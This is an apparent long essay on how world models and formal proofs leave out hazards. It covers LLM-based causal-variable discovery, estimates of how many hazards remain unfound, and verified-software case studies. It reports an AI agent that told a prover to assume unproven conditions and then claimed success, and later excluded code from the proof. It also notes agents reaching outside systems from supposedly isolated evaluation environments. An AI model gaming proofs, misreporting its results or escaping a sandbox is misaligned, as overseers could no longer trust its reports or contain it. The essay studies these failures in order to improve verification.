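A language model's training data covers more industries than any HAZOP team has read about. Sheth, Abdelnabi and Fritz (2024), in *Hypothesizing Missing Causal Variables with LLMs*, tested whether this knowledge helps complete a causal graph. They deleted variables from seven published graphs, with five to 37 variables each, and asked seven language models what was missing.

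In the easiest task, the model chose the missing variable from a list whose other options were unrelated to the subject. GPT-4 was right every time on most graphs, but a model could succeed just by recognising the topic. The researchers therefore deleted two variables and put both on a list of five, only one of which fitted the gap in question. On the larger graphs, most models scored well above the 20% expected from random guessing, and GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 were the most consistent.

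Real modellers have no list to choose from, so in the next task each model made five suggestions of its own. A language model that had the right answer picked the suggestion closest to it and rated their similarity. On a scale up to 1, GPT-4 averaged 0.73, Mixtral 0.70 and Llama 0.55. A stricter measure, which compared the words themselves, gave GPT-4 0.50. Both measures count only the best of the five suggestions, so neither includes the work of discarding the other four.

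The models were also better at identifying missing variables in the middle of a graph than at its edges. They did worse on *sinks*, variables that are effects of others and cause nothing further in the graph. This is a problem for safety because a harm that the specification omits is usually a sink. For example, the load affects the hospital's patients, who don't affect the line.

Results for confounders were mixed. On a protein-signalling graph, GPT-4 and Mixtral scored 0.95, while Zephyr, a smaller model, scored 0.10 and three others scored between 0.20 and 0.30. On a car insurance graph, scores ranged only from 0.53 to 0.78. Whether a model can propose a confounder seems to depend heavily on how much text about the field was in its training data.

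The follow-up, *Context-Aware Reasoning On Parametric Knowledge for Inferring Causal Variables* (Sheth, Abdelnabi and Fritz, 2025), added an eighth graph and newer models, including GPT-4o. It has 120 easy questions, one for each variable in the eight graphs, and more than 3,800 harder ones that include a plausible wrong option. GPT-4 and GPT-4o usually answered the harder questions correctly and rarely chose that option. Smaller open models handled the simple cancer graph but struggled with the 37-variable graph of a patient-monitoring system.

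In both papers, the language model receives a graph that marks where a variable is missing and shows which variables it connects to. The rest of the graph is correct. Sheth and colleagues therefore call the missing variables "known unknowns". A company with an incomplete world model has no such marker. If its world model had 100 variables and it asked a language model for five possible confounders of every pair, it would get 24,750 suggestions, many of them duplicates and most of them probably harmless to leave out. The papers' tests do not measure how well a language model would pick out the few that matter.

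### Checking proposals against data

Some systems let a language model make the proposals but leave the judgement to statistics. Liu, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Discovering and Reasoning of Causality in the Hidden World*, designed one called COAT for cases where each record comes with text or an image. For example, an online seller may have a numerical rating for each purchase and a written review that hints at the reasons. COAT works in a loop:

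1. A language model reads some of the reviews and proposes factors that might explain the ratings.
2. It then reads every review and assigns each factor a value, which turns the text into new columns of data.
3. Statistical tests keep the factors that help to predict the rating once the others are known.
4. COAT selects the records that the surviving factors explain worst, and the language model looks at those for something new.

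The power company could do this with its operators' logbook. COAT would pick out the hours when the line was much hotter than expected from its load alone and pass the notes from those hours to the language model. If the operators had written that the whole town had its air conditioning on, the model might propose hot weather as a missing variable. It would then mark whether the weather was hot in each hour, and the company could adjust for the new variable.

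The loop stops when COAT has found a *Markov blanket*, a set of variables that, once known, leaves no other variable useful for predicting the outcome. An extended version from 2026 applies FCI, a causal discovery algorithm that allows for hidden common causes, and looks for further factors that would settle the direction of a causal arrow. It can also search for a set of factors to adjust for when estimating an effect.

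Liu and colleagues prove that the method recovers the right structure under stated conditions, including that the language model is good enough at proposing useful factors. They also test it on seven benchmarks and on case studies that include brain tumours. Language models helped construct one benchmark, a set of apple reviews, so its hidden factors may be easier for another language model to guess.

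COAT can propose variables that are not in the table, but it relies on finding traces of them in the recorded text or images. If no operator ever wrote about the coating on the line, nothing in the logbook would point to it, although the language model might still propose it from general knowledge.

*CriticAL* (Li, Vajipey and colleagues, 2024) gives a language model the code of a statistical model and a description of the dataset, then has it write small programs that each compute one feature of the data. CriticAL then runs a posterior predictive check on each feature, so the language model only chooses what to check.

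Proposing more checks raises the chance of a false alarm. With 24 independent checks at the 5% level, there is a 71% chance that at least one rejects a correct model. CriticAL therefore divides the level by the number of checks, so each of the 24 is tested at about the 0.2% level. In simulations with known answers, the overall rate of false alarms stayed close to the chosen level. The system also detected more real faults than a standard check of the mean and variance. For instance, when the data had heavier tails than the model allowed, it proposed measuring the tails.

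In an experiment that looks like a test for omitted variables, Li and colleagues simulated measurements of radon, a radioactive gas, that depended on the uranium in the soil and on the floor of the house. They gave CriticAL a model that contained only uranium. Five of its 20 proposed criticisms passed the significance test, and four of those were correctly about the floor. A language model without the statistical filter often recommended adding every column, including two irrelevant ones.

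But the floor was a column in the dataset, so the critic had its name and values even though the statistical model omitted it. Analysts do overlook columns, so the fault is realistic, but it is much easier to correct than an omission from the records themselves. With only load and line temperature, CriticAL could not detect the power company's confounder, because the company's model is observationally equivalent to the truth. CriticAL might do better if it also had a column of times, because a language model could well suggest checking whether successive residuals are correlated.

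CriticAL's criticisms also helped another language model improve statistical models that experts had written. The revised model predicted better than the original by more than two standard errors on 82% of datasets. CriticAL beat a critic that saw only the model's code by that margin on 53% of datasets and lost on 29%. These results measure prediction, and in the power line example the model that predicts better has the wrong slope.

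### Were the answers in the training data?

When a language model names a missing variable, it may have inferred the variable from the rest of the graph or recalled it from its training data. Most of the graphs in these tests are old and well known. The shortness-of-breath graph dates from 1988 and the patient-monitoring graph from 1989, and both appear in many tutorials.

Sheth and colleagues admit that they cannot rule out overlap, because companies do not disclose their training data. They give three reasons to doubt that it explains the results. The task and its written descriptions of the graphs were new, the models never reproduced a graph word for word, and one of the graphs, on Alzheimer's disease, was published after the models' announced training cut-off. GPT-4 scored 0.98 on that graph when the language-model judge rated its answers, its best result on any of the seven graphs.

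This is decent evidence against memorised graphs. It is weaker evidence against memorised variables, because there was a huge literature on what contributes to Alzheimer's disease long before five experts drew this graph. Other research suggests that language models rely heavily on recall. *Failure Modes of LLMs for Causal Reasoning on Narratives* (2024) reports that they often use remembered facts instead of the story they are given, or mistake the order of events for a causal order. Simple changes to the task made their reasoning more reliable.

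A more demanding test would use a variable that nobody had published when the training data ended. Researchers could train a model only on texts from before May 1985, show it the ozone measurements from Halley Bay, and see whether it proposed reactions on the surface of icy clouds. A success would show that a critic can propose a variable that is missing from its training texts. The published benchmarks cannot show this, because researchers mark them against known answers, which the model may have seen in training.

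For many safety cases, recalling known facts would be enough. Many people knew that hot air warms a power line and that hospitals need electricity, so the company only needed a critic who would mention these facts. A language model trained on accounts of thousands of accidents is useful even if it never produces an original idea. The newest model in the tests by Sheth and by Li and their colleagues is GPT-4o, so current models could well score higher. Current models were also trained on more text, which makes it harder to tell how much of any improvement comes from recall.

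### Estimating how much remains unfound

After a critic stops finding missing variables, it would help to know how many remain. Statisticians can sometimes estimate this from the pattern of what people have already found.

Suppose an operator has sorted 100 incidents by type of hazard, and 12 of the types have occurred exactly once. The *Good–Turing estimate*, which I. J. Good published in 1953 and credited to Alan Turing, is

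share of incidents from unseen types ≈ types seen once / number of incidents = 12/100 = 12%.

To see why, suppose we set aside one of the 100 incidents at random. Its type is missing from the other 99 only if that type occurred exactly once, which is true of 12 of the 100 incidents. If incidents are independent and the hazards don't change, the next incident is in nearly the same position as the one set aside, so there is about a 12% chance that it will be of a type nobody has recorded.

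The operator can make this estimate without guessing what the unseen types are or how many there may be. The operator could then use it to decide how much probability to reserve for surprises, which Karni and Vierø leave to the decision maker. But the estimate is rough, and the true share might easily be 5% or 20%. Herbert Robbins proved in 1968 that its root-mean-square error is less than one divided by the square root of the number of incidents, so here it is below 10 percentage points.

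An error of that size is a serious limitation for rare disasters. A hazard that causes one incident in 10,000 would almost certainly be absent from the records, and it would contribute only 0.01 percentage points to the estimate. Good–Turing measures how often unseen types will occur, without weighting them by how much harm they do.

The estimate also depends on how people classify incidents. If a clerk files the 12 one-off incidents together under "other", no type has occurred exactly once and the estimate drops to zero, although the hazards are the same. An operator with a narrow ontology will tend to group incidents this way, because unfamiliar events look like variants of familiar ones. If the company hands the line over to an AI controller, the next incident no longer comes from the same process as the earlier ones, and the old records provide little evidence about hazards that the controller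 itself creates.

*Capture–recapture* uses two critics instead of a history of incidents. Biologists developed it to count animals. They mark the fish they catch, release them, and see what share of a second catch has marks. Suppose one critic finds 20 hazards in a world model, another working separately finds 15, and 10 appear on both lists. The second critic found half of the first critic's hazards. If it found half of all hazards, its 15 must be half the total, so

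total ≈ 20 × 15 / 10 = 30.

The two lists contain 25 different hazards, which leaves an estimated five that neither critic found. Software engineers have used the same calculation since the early 1990s to estimate how many faults remain after several people inspect a program.

### Shared blind spots

The step from "half of the first critic's hazards" to "half of all hazards" assumes that the hazards one critic finds are no easier for the other critic to find than the remaining hazards. This is rarely true. Suppose the model has 60 hazards, 30 of which are in the textbooks that both critics studied. The other 30 are in no textbook, and neither critic finds any of them. The first critic finds two thirds of the textbook hazards and the second finds half, independently of each other. On average they report 20 and 15, with 10 in common. The estimate is again 30 hazards in total, with five unfound,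 but 35 are actually unfound.

In general, let p be the chance that the first critic finds a given hazard and q the chance that the second does. With many hazards, the estimate comes out at about

true total / (1 + covariance of p and q / (average p × average q)).

The covariance is positive when the same hazards are hard for both critics, which makes the estimate too low. In the example, the covariance equals the product of the averages, so the estimate is half the true total. If the critics have complementary strengths, the covariance is negative and the estimate is too high, which is the better error for a safety engineer to make.

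The problem is worse when the critics are copies of the same model. Suppose an engineer runs one language model twice, gets 20 hazards each time, and finds 18 on both lists. The formula estimates a total of 22.2 hazards, and the two lists already contain 22. The analysis seems almost complete because the same model produced nearly the same list twice.

Separate teams do not guarantee independent faults either. In 1986 John Knight and Nancy Leveson published an experiment in which 27 programmers at two universities wrote programs to the same specification without consulting each other. Knight and Leveson ran a million tests on each program. Different programs failed on the same inputs far more often than they would have if their faults had been independent, apparently because some parts of the problem were hard for everybody.

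Language models from different companies also make similar mistakes. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim et al., 2025) compared more than 350 models. On one set of benchmark questions, when two models were both wrong, they gave the same wrong answer 60% of the time. On a question with four options, two models picking wrong answers at random would agree only a third of the time. Models that shared a developer or architecture had more errors in common, but the larger and more accurate models had highly correlated errors even when they shared neither. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (Goel et al., 2025) also found that models' mistakes become more similar as the models become more capable.

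These measurements concern wrong answers to exam questions, and giving the same wrong answer is not quite the same as overlooking the same hazard. The scores from Sheth and colleagues are more relevant. With the language-model judge, six of the seven models had their lowest score on the car-insurance graph, and GPT-4 had its second-lowest score there, even though the models came from several developers. A company that asked all seven about car insurance would probably get a good deal of agreement and underestimate how much was missing.

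Adding a third critic helps somewhat. If two language models' lists agree closely but a line engineer's list overlaps little with either, the models probably miss some of the same hazards, and the company can correct the estimate for this. But hazards that all three critics miss appear on none of the lists, so every such correction depends on an assumption about them that the company cannot check from the lists.

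Engineers can also test a critic by deleting known variables from a copy of the world model and counting how many the critic restores. For example, if it restores 15 of 20 deleted variables and also proposes 30 genuine omissions, its detection rate of 75% suggests 40 genuine omissions in total. This check does not require a second, independent critic, but it has a similar bias, because engineers can delete only variables they have thought of, which are probably easier to find than those nobody put in the model.

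The estimates are therefore more useful as warnings than as reassurance. Little overlap between two lists is a good reason to keep looking. Heavy overlap suggests that few hazards remain only if the critics learned from different sources, as a line engineer and a hospital administrator would have. Even then, the company should treat an estimate of five remaining hazards as a minimum.

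## How omissions in formally verified systems came to light

People have been proving software correct for decades, so there is a record of what their proofs left out and how people noticed the omissions. Every such proof relies on things it does not prove, such as the hardware, the compiler and the specification. These make up the *trusted computing base*, which *Verifying Device Drivers with Pancake* (2025) describes as the main threat to the validity of a verification result.

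### Three verified distributed systems

A distributed system keeps copies of the same data on several servers. The copies have to stay consistent even if some servers crash or messages get lost. In 2015 and 2016, researchers published proofs for three such systems, IronFleet, Verdi and Chapar. For *An Empirical Study on the Correctness of Formally Verified Distributed Systems* (2017), Fonseca, Zhang and colleagues spent more than eight months looking for faults in these systems. They read the code and specifications, simulated network and disk errors, and checked whether a fault in one system also occurred in the others.

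"An Empirical Study on the Correctness of Formally Verified Distributed Systems" (Fonseca et al., 2017) reports 16 bugs. Three were in the verification tools and two in specifications. The other 11 were in or around the *shim layer*, the unverified code that connects the verified part to the network and the disk.

Most of the shim-layer bugs came from false assumptions about the environment. Chapar's proof assumed a reliable network, but its servers used a protocol that can lose or duplicate messages, so an old update could arrive twice and overwrite newer data. Verdi erased its previous backup before the new one was safely on disk, so a crash between the two steps lost data.

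One crash happened in code that a tool had generated from Verdi's verified source. When a server that had missed more than 500,000 requests tried to catch up, the server helping it ran out of stack memory, which programs use to keep track of unfinished function calls. Verdi's proof did not cover memory use, so it did not rule out this failure.

IronFleet's specification did not require the servers to carry out each request exactly once. The code did this anyway, but when Fonseca and colleagues changed seven lines to remove the protection against duplicates, the altered program still passed verification. The developers replied that they had known about the omission and did not consider it a bug. Even so, an application that relied on the missing guarantee could have returned wrong results.

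Fonseca and colleagues turned this into a general test. Their tool disables pieces of a program at random and runs the verifier again. If the program still passes, the specification may lack a requirement that the programmers had in mind. Rediscovering the IronFleet gap took an average of 18 to 8,015 attempts, depending on which function they tested. The same method could reveal that the power line's specification omits the hospital, but only if a programmer had already written a rule to protect the hospital.

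### The WPA2 handshake

WPA2 is a security standard for Wi-Fi. When a phone joins a network, it and the router exchange four messages, called a handshake, to confirm each other's identity and agree on a new encryption key. A 2005 proof established that this key stays secret, as Vanhoef (2017) said in *Key Reinstallation Attacks*, a talk to the Wi-Fi Alliance.

The phone then installs the key, which means it starts encrypting with it. Each packet uses a number that must never repeat under the same key. In *Key Reinstallation Attacks*, the paper behind the talk, Vanhoef and Piessens showed that an attacker could make a device reinstall a key it was already using, which resets this number. An eavesdropper may then be able to decrypt some traffic without learning the key. The 2005 theorem was still true, because the key was still secret. But its model did not define when a device installs the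 key, so the proof placed no limit on how often a device could install it.

It took 12 years for anyone to publish the key reinstallation flaw in WPA2. *KRACKing WPA2 by Forcing Nonce Reuse* (Vanhoef, 2017) traces the discovery to a question at Vanhoef's PhD defence in July 2016 about whether WPA2 was really secure. It seemed to be, since it had a proof and nobody had broken it in 14 years. Later, when he was supposed to be finishing another paper, he reread some networking code and wondered what would happen if the function that installs the key ran twice. The proof probably contributed to the delay by giving people a reason not to look.

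Vanhoef and Piessens proposed countermeasures, but in 2018 they found new variants of the attack that bypassed them. By 2020 other researchers had built a model in which the numbers could repeat. They found the attack in the model without countermeasures, then proved that certain countermeasures prevent it. Automated reasoning could therefore find the flaw, but only after someone had built a model that allowed the numbers to repeat.

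### Hardware below the proof

Proofs about software usually model a processor by what its instructions do to the values in its registers and memory. Running those instructions on a real processor also takes time, uses power and produces heat. A *side channel* is a route by which such effects reveal secret information.

In 2009 researchers completed a proof that seL4, the core of an operating system, behaves as specified. In 2013 they added a proof that it can prevent programs from passing information to each other without permission, but they excluded leaks through timing. In 2018 several teams disclosed the processor flaws Spectre and Meltdown. To save time, a processor guesses which instructions come next and starts on them early. If it guesses wrong, it discards the results, so the usual software model omits this work. But the discarded work affects how quickly the processor can fetch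 certain data afterwards, and a program could use these timing differences to infer data it had no permission to read.

Processors had worked this way since the 1990s. One of the discoverers, Paul Kocher, had published timing attacks on cryptography in 1996. Jann Horn at Google found the flaws independently after studying processor manuals. The seL4 researchers knew that their model left out timing and that timing can leak information, so in a sense the omission was known, but they did not know about this particular leak.

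In software models, memory also keeps a value until a program changes it. A real memory chip stores each bit as a charge in a cell, and engineers have packed the cells so closely that repeatedly accessing one row can change bits in neighbouring rows. In 2014 Yoongu Kim, Onur Mutlu and colleagues tested 129 memory modules and found such *disturbance errors* in 110 of them. The next year, security researchers at Google showed that a program could exploit these errors to take control of a computer.

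Chip engineers had known since the first commercial memory chips in the early 1970s that cells could disturb each other, and manufacturers tested for it. But the oldest affected module in the 2014 study dated from 2010, the year after the first seL4 proof. The assumption that memory keeps its values may therefore have been adequate when the researchers made it, and become false as cells shrank. Checking the assumption against 2009 hardware might not have revealed a problem.

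Some researchers have since extended proofs down to the hardware. *Granite* (2026) verifies a processor design against a contract of about 700 lines, which specifies both what instructions compute and what they leak. The proof still relies on an abstract model of memory, so it would not cover a disturbance missing from that model. *Scaling Verification of Cryptographic Software with Aeneas, Rust, and Lean* (2026) describes a project that delegates most of its proof work to AI agents and declares side channels out of scope for its Rust code. This declaration makes the omission visible to readers but does not remove it.

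### Proofs written by AI agents

AI agents have made proofs much easier to produce, so there are more proofs whose assumptions somebody has to examine. *The Prover Is the Judge* (Philipp, 2026) describes how agents wrote and verified a collection of security software. The prover confirmed 49,280 separate conditions, yet the collection contained defects.

In one program, an agent swapped two fields when calculating encryption keys for SSH, a protocol for logging in to remote computers. The program passed every proof because, for this program, the agent had proved only the absence of run-time errors such as overflows, and nobody had specified how to calculate the keys. When the program communicated with OpenSSH, which other people had written, the first encrypted message failed. In another case, an encoder was correct only for the smallest of several settings, and official test data for the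 larger ones exposed the mistake.

Philipp points out that an agent that writes both a program and its tests may build the same wrong assumption into both. If the agent had written both ends of the SSH connection, they might have swapped the fields in the same way and communicated without errors. OpenSSH was a good test because its programmers had interpreted the standard independently.

Agents can also create omissions to get a proof accepted. Early in the project, an agent that couldn't prove some conditions instructed the prover to assume them, then reported success. After Philipp's instructions ruled this out, the agent excluded code from the proof in many places instead. Human review caught the first evasion, but no automatic check enforces the rule, because some exclusions are legitimate. *After Cheap Discovery* (2026) warns that organisations under pressure to release a product may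 similarly weaken a specification until the code passes, and recommends reviewing changes to specifications as carefully as changes to code.

*Lean proved this program was correct; then I found a bug* describes a compression library that ten AI agents wrote and verified. A central theorem states that decompressing a compressed file returns the original, for any input under a gigabyte. Another AI agent then tested the library by *fuzzing*, or running it on huge numbers of generated inputs to see whether it fails. In about 105.8 million runs over about 19 hours, the agent found no memory faults in the library's verified code. It did find one in the Lean runtime, which every compiled Lean program relies on, and a way to crash the library's archive reader, which nobody had verified. Work on the library had begun only about two months earlier, in February 2026, according to *My Lean 4 Experience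 and the Future of Software* (2026).

The largest recent effort is OSS-Verify, which Anthropic and the verification company Theorem announced in October 2026. AI agents proved that 239 test programs for 123 open-source libraries never crash on inputs below 64 megabytes, and found hundreds of bugs in the process. In *Pre-QED*, Lim, Tu and colleagues (2026) examined the theorem statements and found that they cover much less than the full libraries. Each test program usually makes one fixed sequence of calls, so its proof does not apply to programs that use the library differently.

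In an invented example, a library reads data from a stream. The test program opens the stream, reads once and closes it. A proof that this program never crashes is correct, but it doesn't cover a second read. If another program reads 40 bytes twice from a 64-byte stream, the second read runs 16 bytes past the end, because the library compares each request with the stream's total length instead of the number of bytes remaining.

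Lim and colleagues found that the test programs for 29 of the real libraries used, on average, 22.1% of the available functions. They built replacements that call functions in any order the documentation allows, which raised the average to 89.3%. Nobody has yet proved these larger programs safe, which will be harder because a library's state can change over arbitrarily long sequences of calls. Fuzzing with them has already revealed new bugs, although Lim and colleagues don't report how many. РБК-Украина's news report *Скрытые ошибки в ПО* says Anthropic also acknowledged that the guarantees cover only the properties, inputs and assumptions in each proof.

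In 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic both disclosed that AI agents had reached outside systems from evaluation environments that the developers had wrongly assumed were isolated.

### Faults inside the scope of a proof

Verified components have a much better record on the properties that their proofs cover. Fonseca and colleagues looked for mistakes in how the three systems implemented their protocols, which are hard to get right, and found none. They also sampled a year of bug reports from four unverified systems in real use. Of the 555 bugs, 12 were in the protocols, including at least one in each system. They caution against comparing total numbers of bugs, because the unverified systems are larger and have far more users. Still, finding no protocol bugs in eight months of searching is strong evidence that the proofs worked.

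An earlier study of compilers, which translate source code into machine code, had a similar result. In 2011, Yang and colleagues found more than 325 bugs in 11 compilers. Eleven of the bugs were in CompCert, a compiler with a formal proof, but none of those 11 were in its verified optimisation stages.

Fonseca and colleagues attribute this to redundancy. A verified component can violate a property its proof is meant to cover only if the program contains a mistake and an error in the specification or verifier hides it. The shim layer lacks this protection, so a single mistake there is enough to cause a violation.

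The guarantee from formal verification also weakens if the specification or the proof contains errors. *Verification Theatre* (Kobeissi, 2026) reports 13 vulnerabilities in two cryptographic libraries whose developers advertised formal verification. Nine were in unverified code. The other four were in the specifications and proofs, and included a false proof and a wrong constant in the mathematical definition of a decompression step. Verification was meant to show that the code matched this definition, so a valid proof would have shown that the code computed the wrong function.

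The developers had said they would be interested in bugs that verification should have caught. Symbolic Software (2026), Kobeissi's firm, then read the verified code and found three of the faults. The firm was in an open dispute with the developers, so it had a motive to present the faults as harshly as possible, but other people can check them. Bhargavan (2026) responded for the developers in *The strengths and limits of formal verification*, writing that it is important to be precise about what formal verification guarantees and that they had started revising their documentation.

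### Comparing the routes of discovery

The time from proof to discovery ranged from almost nothing to 12 years.

| Proof | What it left out | How people found the omission | Delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three distributed systems, 2015–2016 | Unreliable networks, interrupted disk writes, memory limits | Reading code and simulating failures | 1–2 years |
| WPA2 key stays secret, 2005 | Installation of the key | Rereading code, partly by chance | 12 years |
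| seL4 controls information flow, 2013 | Leaks through timing | Knowledge of processors and cryptography | 5 years |
| seL4 behaves as specified, 2009 | Disturbance between memory cells | Testing memory chips | 5 years |
| SSH program has no run-time errors, 2026 | How to calculate the keys | Connecting to an independent program | Found during development |
| Compression is reversible, 2026 | Faults in the runtime and the archive reader | Fuzzing by an AI agent | Weeks |
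| Library test programs never crash, 2026 | Other ways to use the libraries | Reading the theorems | Weeks |

Testing the real system, for example by randomising the load on the power line, can expose an omission that nobody has thought of, but only if the test triggers it and the result looks wrong. The fuzzer found the fault in the Lean runtime because the fault produced a detectable memory error. It would not have found the missing requirement in IronFleet, because the servers were behaving correctly. Testers also choose which conditions to create, and Fonseca and colleagues duplicated messages because they already knew that networks duplicate them.

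Engineers can find an omission before anything fails by reading the assumptions, which works best when these are explicit and few. *Using Proof Dependencies to Manage Verification Projects* (2026) proposes identifying which assumptions each proof used, so that engineers can review or test them and see which proofs are affected if one is false. Fonseca and colleagues found that the code containing the faulty assumptions was typically only a few hundred lines long, a tiny part of the trusted computing base.

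A formal statement that looks right may not match the running program. FlashProve, Anthropic's system for proving which language model produced a reply, exists as a paper, a formal protocol and working code, and Anthropic does not promise that the three agree, according to Help Net Security's *Anthropic open-sources FlashProve, its provable inference prototype for MoE models* (2026). Somebody has to check the formal statements by hand.

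A larger proof can do some of this checking automatically. *Extending concurrent separation logic to the hardware level* (2026) describes AI agents that verify xv6, a small operating system, and write specifications for its individual functions. If an error in one of these specifications conflicts with another part of the system, the proof of the overall theorem fails. The overall theorem gets no such check, because no larger proof depends on it. Omissions like the hospital would be in this theorem, so it needs the most attention from people outside the project.

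Reading the seL4 proof would have shown that it excluded timing, but not how a processor's discarded guesses could reveal secrets. Discovering this required knowledge of processors and of attacks on cryptography. Chip engineers knew about memory disturbance long before it concerned people who verify software. In both cases, the people with the relevant knowledge were working on something else. An organisation can improve its chances of finding such omissions by consulting people from other fields early, although it first has to guess which fields are relevant.

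Chance played a part even in some deliberate searches. Vanhoef noticed the function that installs the WPA2 key when he was not looking for a flaw, but he had studied Wi-Fi security for years and recognised why installing the key a second time might matter. Fonseca and colleagues discovered that if the prover crashed, IronFleet's build tool could report success for any program, even one that asserted a falsehood. They noticed only because an unrelated fault had crashed the prover. One of the bugs that Kobeissi describes caused real decryption failures in the messaging app Signal.

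These cases cannot show which route finds the largest share of omissions, because they include only omissions that someone found. The list over-represents omissions that cause crashes or that security researchers have a reason to look for, and people are more likely to publish a surprising failure than a search that found nothing. Fonseca and colleagues advise care in generalising from 16 bugs in three systems, and they looked mainly at source code and specifications, so they may have missed faults elsewhere in the trusted computing base. The cases also do not measure how often verified systems fail, because nobody has counted the systems whose models turned out to be good enough.

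The short delays in the recent cases are not good evidence that people now find omissions faster. Easier fuzzing and AI agents probably help, but a flaw in a 2026 proof can only be on the list if somebody found it within months. If an omission in a current proof takes as long to find as the one in WPA2, nobody will know about it until 2038.

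## What a guaranteed-safe AI claim can cover

A developer who wants to certify an AI system today cannot wait 12 years to learn what its world model left out, so Dalrymple and colleagues make coverage part of their definition of guaranteed safety. The system needs a world model that covers all potential future effects of the system and its environment that are relevant to the safety specification. If feasible, the model should also *over-approximate* these effects, which means it should allow everything that can happen and may also allow things that can't.

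This requirement allows a model to omit irrelevant details, such as the colour of the power company's pylons. But a modeller who has never thought of the weather has no reason to consider it relevant to line temperature. The verifier cannot check the requirement either, because it receives only the AI system's policy and the world model. A system with an unmodelled pathway can therefore have a valid certificate without meeting the definition, and nobody could tell this from the certificate.

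### Six levels of world model

Dalrymple and colleagues rank approaches to world modelling from 0 to 5 by how much safety each would provide if it succeeded. Different omissions are possible at each level.

| Level | World model | What may still be missing |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | None, so assumptions are implicit in the training data and the system's design | Anything, and there is no list of variables to inspect |
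| 1 | A trained black-box simulator | Anything absent from the training data, and nobody can read which causes the simulator includes |
| 2 | A machine-learned distribution over causal models, tested against models that people have written | Causes that appear in none of the candidate models |
| 3 | Causal models that human experts have fully audited | Causes that all the auditors overlook |
| 4 | Models proven to be sound abstractions of the laws of physics | Facts about the starting conditions, and anything outside the range where the laws are known to hold |
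| 5 | None, because the specification has to hold in every possible world | No causes, but few useful specifications hold in every world |

A harm that the specification has no variable for can be missing at every level.

A level 2 system would give each candidate causal model a probability and update it as data arrived. Suppose it starts by giving one third to each of the three models that fit the company's records equally well. Because all three make the records equally probable, Bayes's theorem leaves each at one third no matter how many records there are. This is still better than being confident in a slope of 1.6. A verifier would have to account for a one-in-three chance that cutting the load does not cool the line at all, so it would probably not certify the controller, and the company would have a reason to run an experiment.

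The improvement requires at least one candidate model to include a hidden common cause. If every candidate contains only an arrow from load to temperature, all the probability goes to models with a slope near 1.6. Dalrymple and colleagues expect more computation to bring such a system closer to the correct probabilities, but more computation does not help if the right model is not among the candidates.

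Level 4 would rule out unknown physical mechanisms. However, Dalrymple and colleagues acknowledge that even a perfect model of physical dynamics would not show whether a molecule is toxic to humans, because toxicity also depends on facts about human cells that nobody can deduce from physics. Similarly, nobody can deduce from physical laws that there is a hospital at the end of the power line.

Developers can mix levels within one system. They might have strong proofs about a vehicle's sensors and a much weaker model of how other drivers behave. The guarantee for the whole vehicle then depends on the weaker model wherever other drivers matter.

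### From all causal pathways to audited assumptions

Britain's Advanced Research and Invention Agency has changed its emphasis since 2024. In version 1.1 of the programme thesis, Dalrymple wanted a language for building models of "all the causal pathways" by which an AI system deployed for a specific task might cause harm. The thesis argued that the world is too complex to write down a fixed ontology, so it proposed a framework in which AI systems and human experts would develop an ontology for each application. Teams of people would then audit the models, which would serve as the "root of trust" for certification.

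The same thesis limited applications to problems that were predictable and "known in principle". This excluded problems whose outcomes depended too heavily on small differences in starting conditions, and those whose main difficulty was a lack of scientific consensus or detailed measurements. Ideally, a problem would be difficult because there were "just a lot of moving parts".

This was a sensible way to choose a first demonstration, but it selects problems in which unknown unknowns are less likely. Successfully balancing a power grid would show that the tools can handle many known causes at once, but it would be weak evidence about fields where important causes are still undiscovered. The criterion is also hard to apply in advance. In 1984, atmospheric chemists might well have said that ozone was known in principle, since they had detailed models and decades of measurements, but those models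 lacked the reactions on icy clouds.

In the May 2026 version, Ammann relies more heavily on people to check the models. The agency has moved £18 million from fine-tuning AI models to building tools for modelling and proof. The planned tools would point out edge cases, counterexamples and hidden assumptions to auditors, and help people express knowledge that is tacit or spread among several parties. Run-time monitoring would provide another layer of defence.

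These tools would find different omissions. A search for counterexamples can only find situations that the model can describe. In the company's model, which has no variable for weather, it could find a strange combination of load and temperature but never a hot day. If asked what the model leaves out, line engineers could mention the weather immediately.

Ammann suggests that in scientific fields with uncertain causal structure, verification may have to aim for consistency instead of correctness. This goal is realistic but offers much less protection. The company's model of its power line would meet it, since the model is consistent, and the model also fits all of the company's records.

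### Sound but incomplete models

The main defence of guaranteed-safe AI is that a model can leave things out and still support a valid guarantee. Ammann makes this argument in *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI*, using logic's distinction between soundness and completeness. A model is *sound* if everything it implies is true, and *complete* if it implies everything that is true. A model that specifies only that a temperature stays below 50 degrees is very incomplete. But if the temperature does stay below 50, the model is sound, and this may be all a safety proof needs.

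Dalrymple and colleagues give a formal definition of a *sound abstraction* that includes probabilities. Without them, it goes as follows. Let x be a complete state of the real system, and let f(x) be the set of states that can come next. Let a(x) be the set of descriptions of x in the model's vocabulary, and let g give the descriptions that the model allows after one step. The model is a sound abstraction if

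a(f(x)) ⊆ g(a(x)) for every real state x.

In words, take any real state, let the real system move one step, and describe the result. The model must have allowed that description.

Repeating the step gives a safety guarantee. If the model's starting descriptions include the real starting state, its permitted descriptions include the real state after every step. If none of the permitted descriptions is ever unsafe, the real system never reaches a state that counts as unsafe in the model's vocabulary.

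The method is powerful because the condition covers every real state x, including its air temperature, wind and unknown causes, even though the model mentions none of them. But checking the condition requires knowledge of f, the behaviour of the real system. At level 4 this knowledge comes from physics. In other cases somebody has to assume that the condition holds, perhaps after experiments. Fawkes and colleagues' theorem implies that no experiment can confirm it for every combination of continuous conditions without further assumptions.

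### An interval for the power line

Suppose that the company learns from an experiment that each unit of load heats the line by one unit. It still has no idea what else affects the temperature, so its engineers write

Y = X + D, where D is anywhere between −1.5 and 1.5.

D stands for every other influence. The model is nondeterministic, so the guarantee must hold for every value of D in this range. With a ceiling of 2, the verifier accepts only controllers that keep the load at or below 0.5.

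On the hot afternoon from earlier, the air adds 1.2 units of heat. Under the company's old model, cutting the load from 2 to 1 counted as safe, but it left the line at about 2.2. The new model allows for temperatures up to 2.5 at a load of 1, so the verifier rejects that plan. At a load of 0.5 the line reaches about 1.7, which is safe. The guarantee holds even though nobody has thought of the weather. The correlation between air heat and load doesn't affect it either, because the proof covers the worst value of D at every load.

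An interval can therefore cover an unnamed cause of a named outcome, but the guarantee fails if the effect is larger than the interval allows. If the air adds 1.9 units, a load of 0.5 produces a temperature of 2.4. Air heat and noise together exceed 1.5 about 14% of the time, so this interval is much too narrow.

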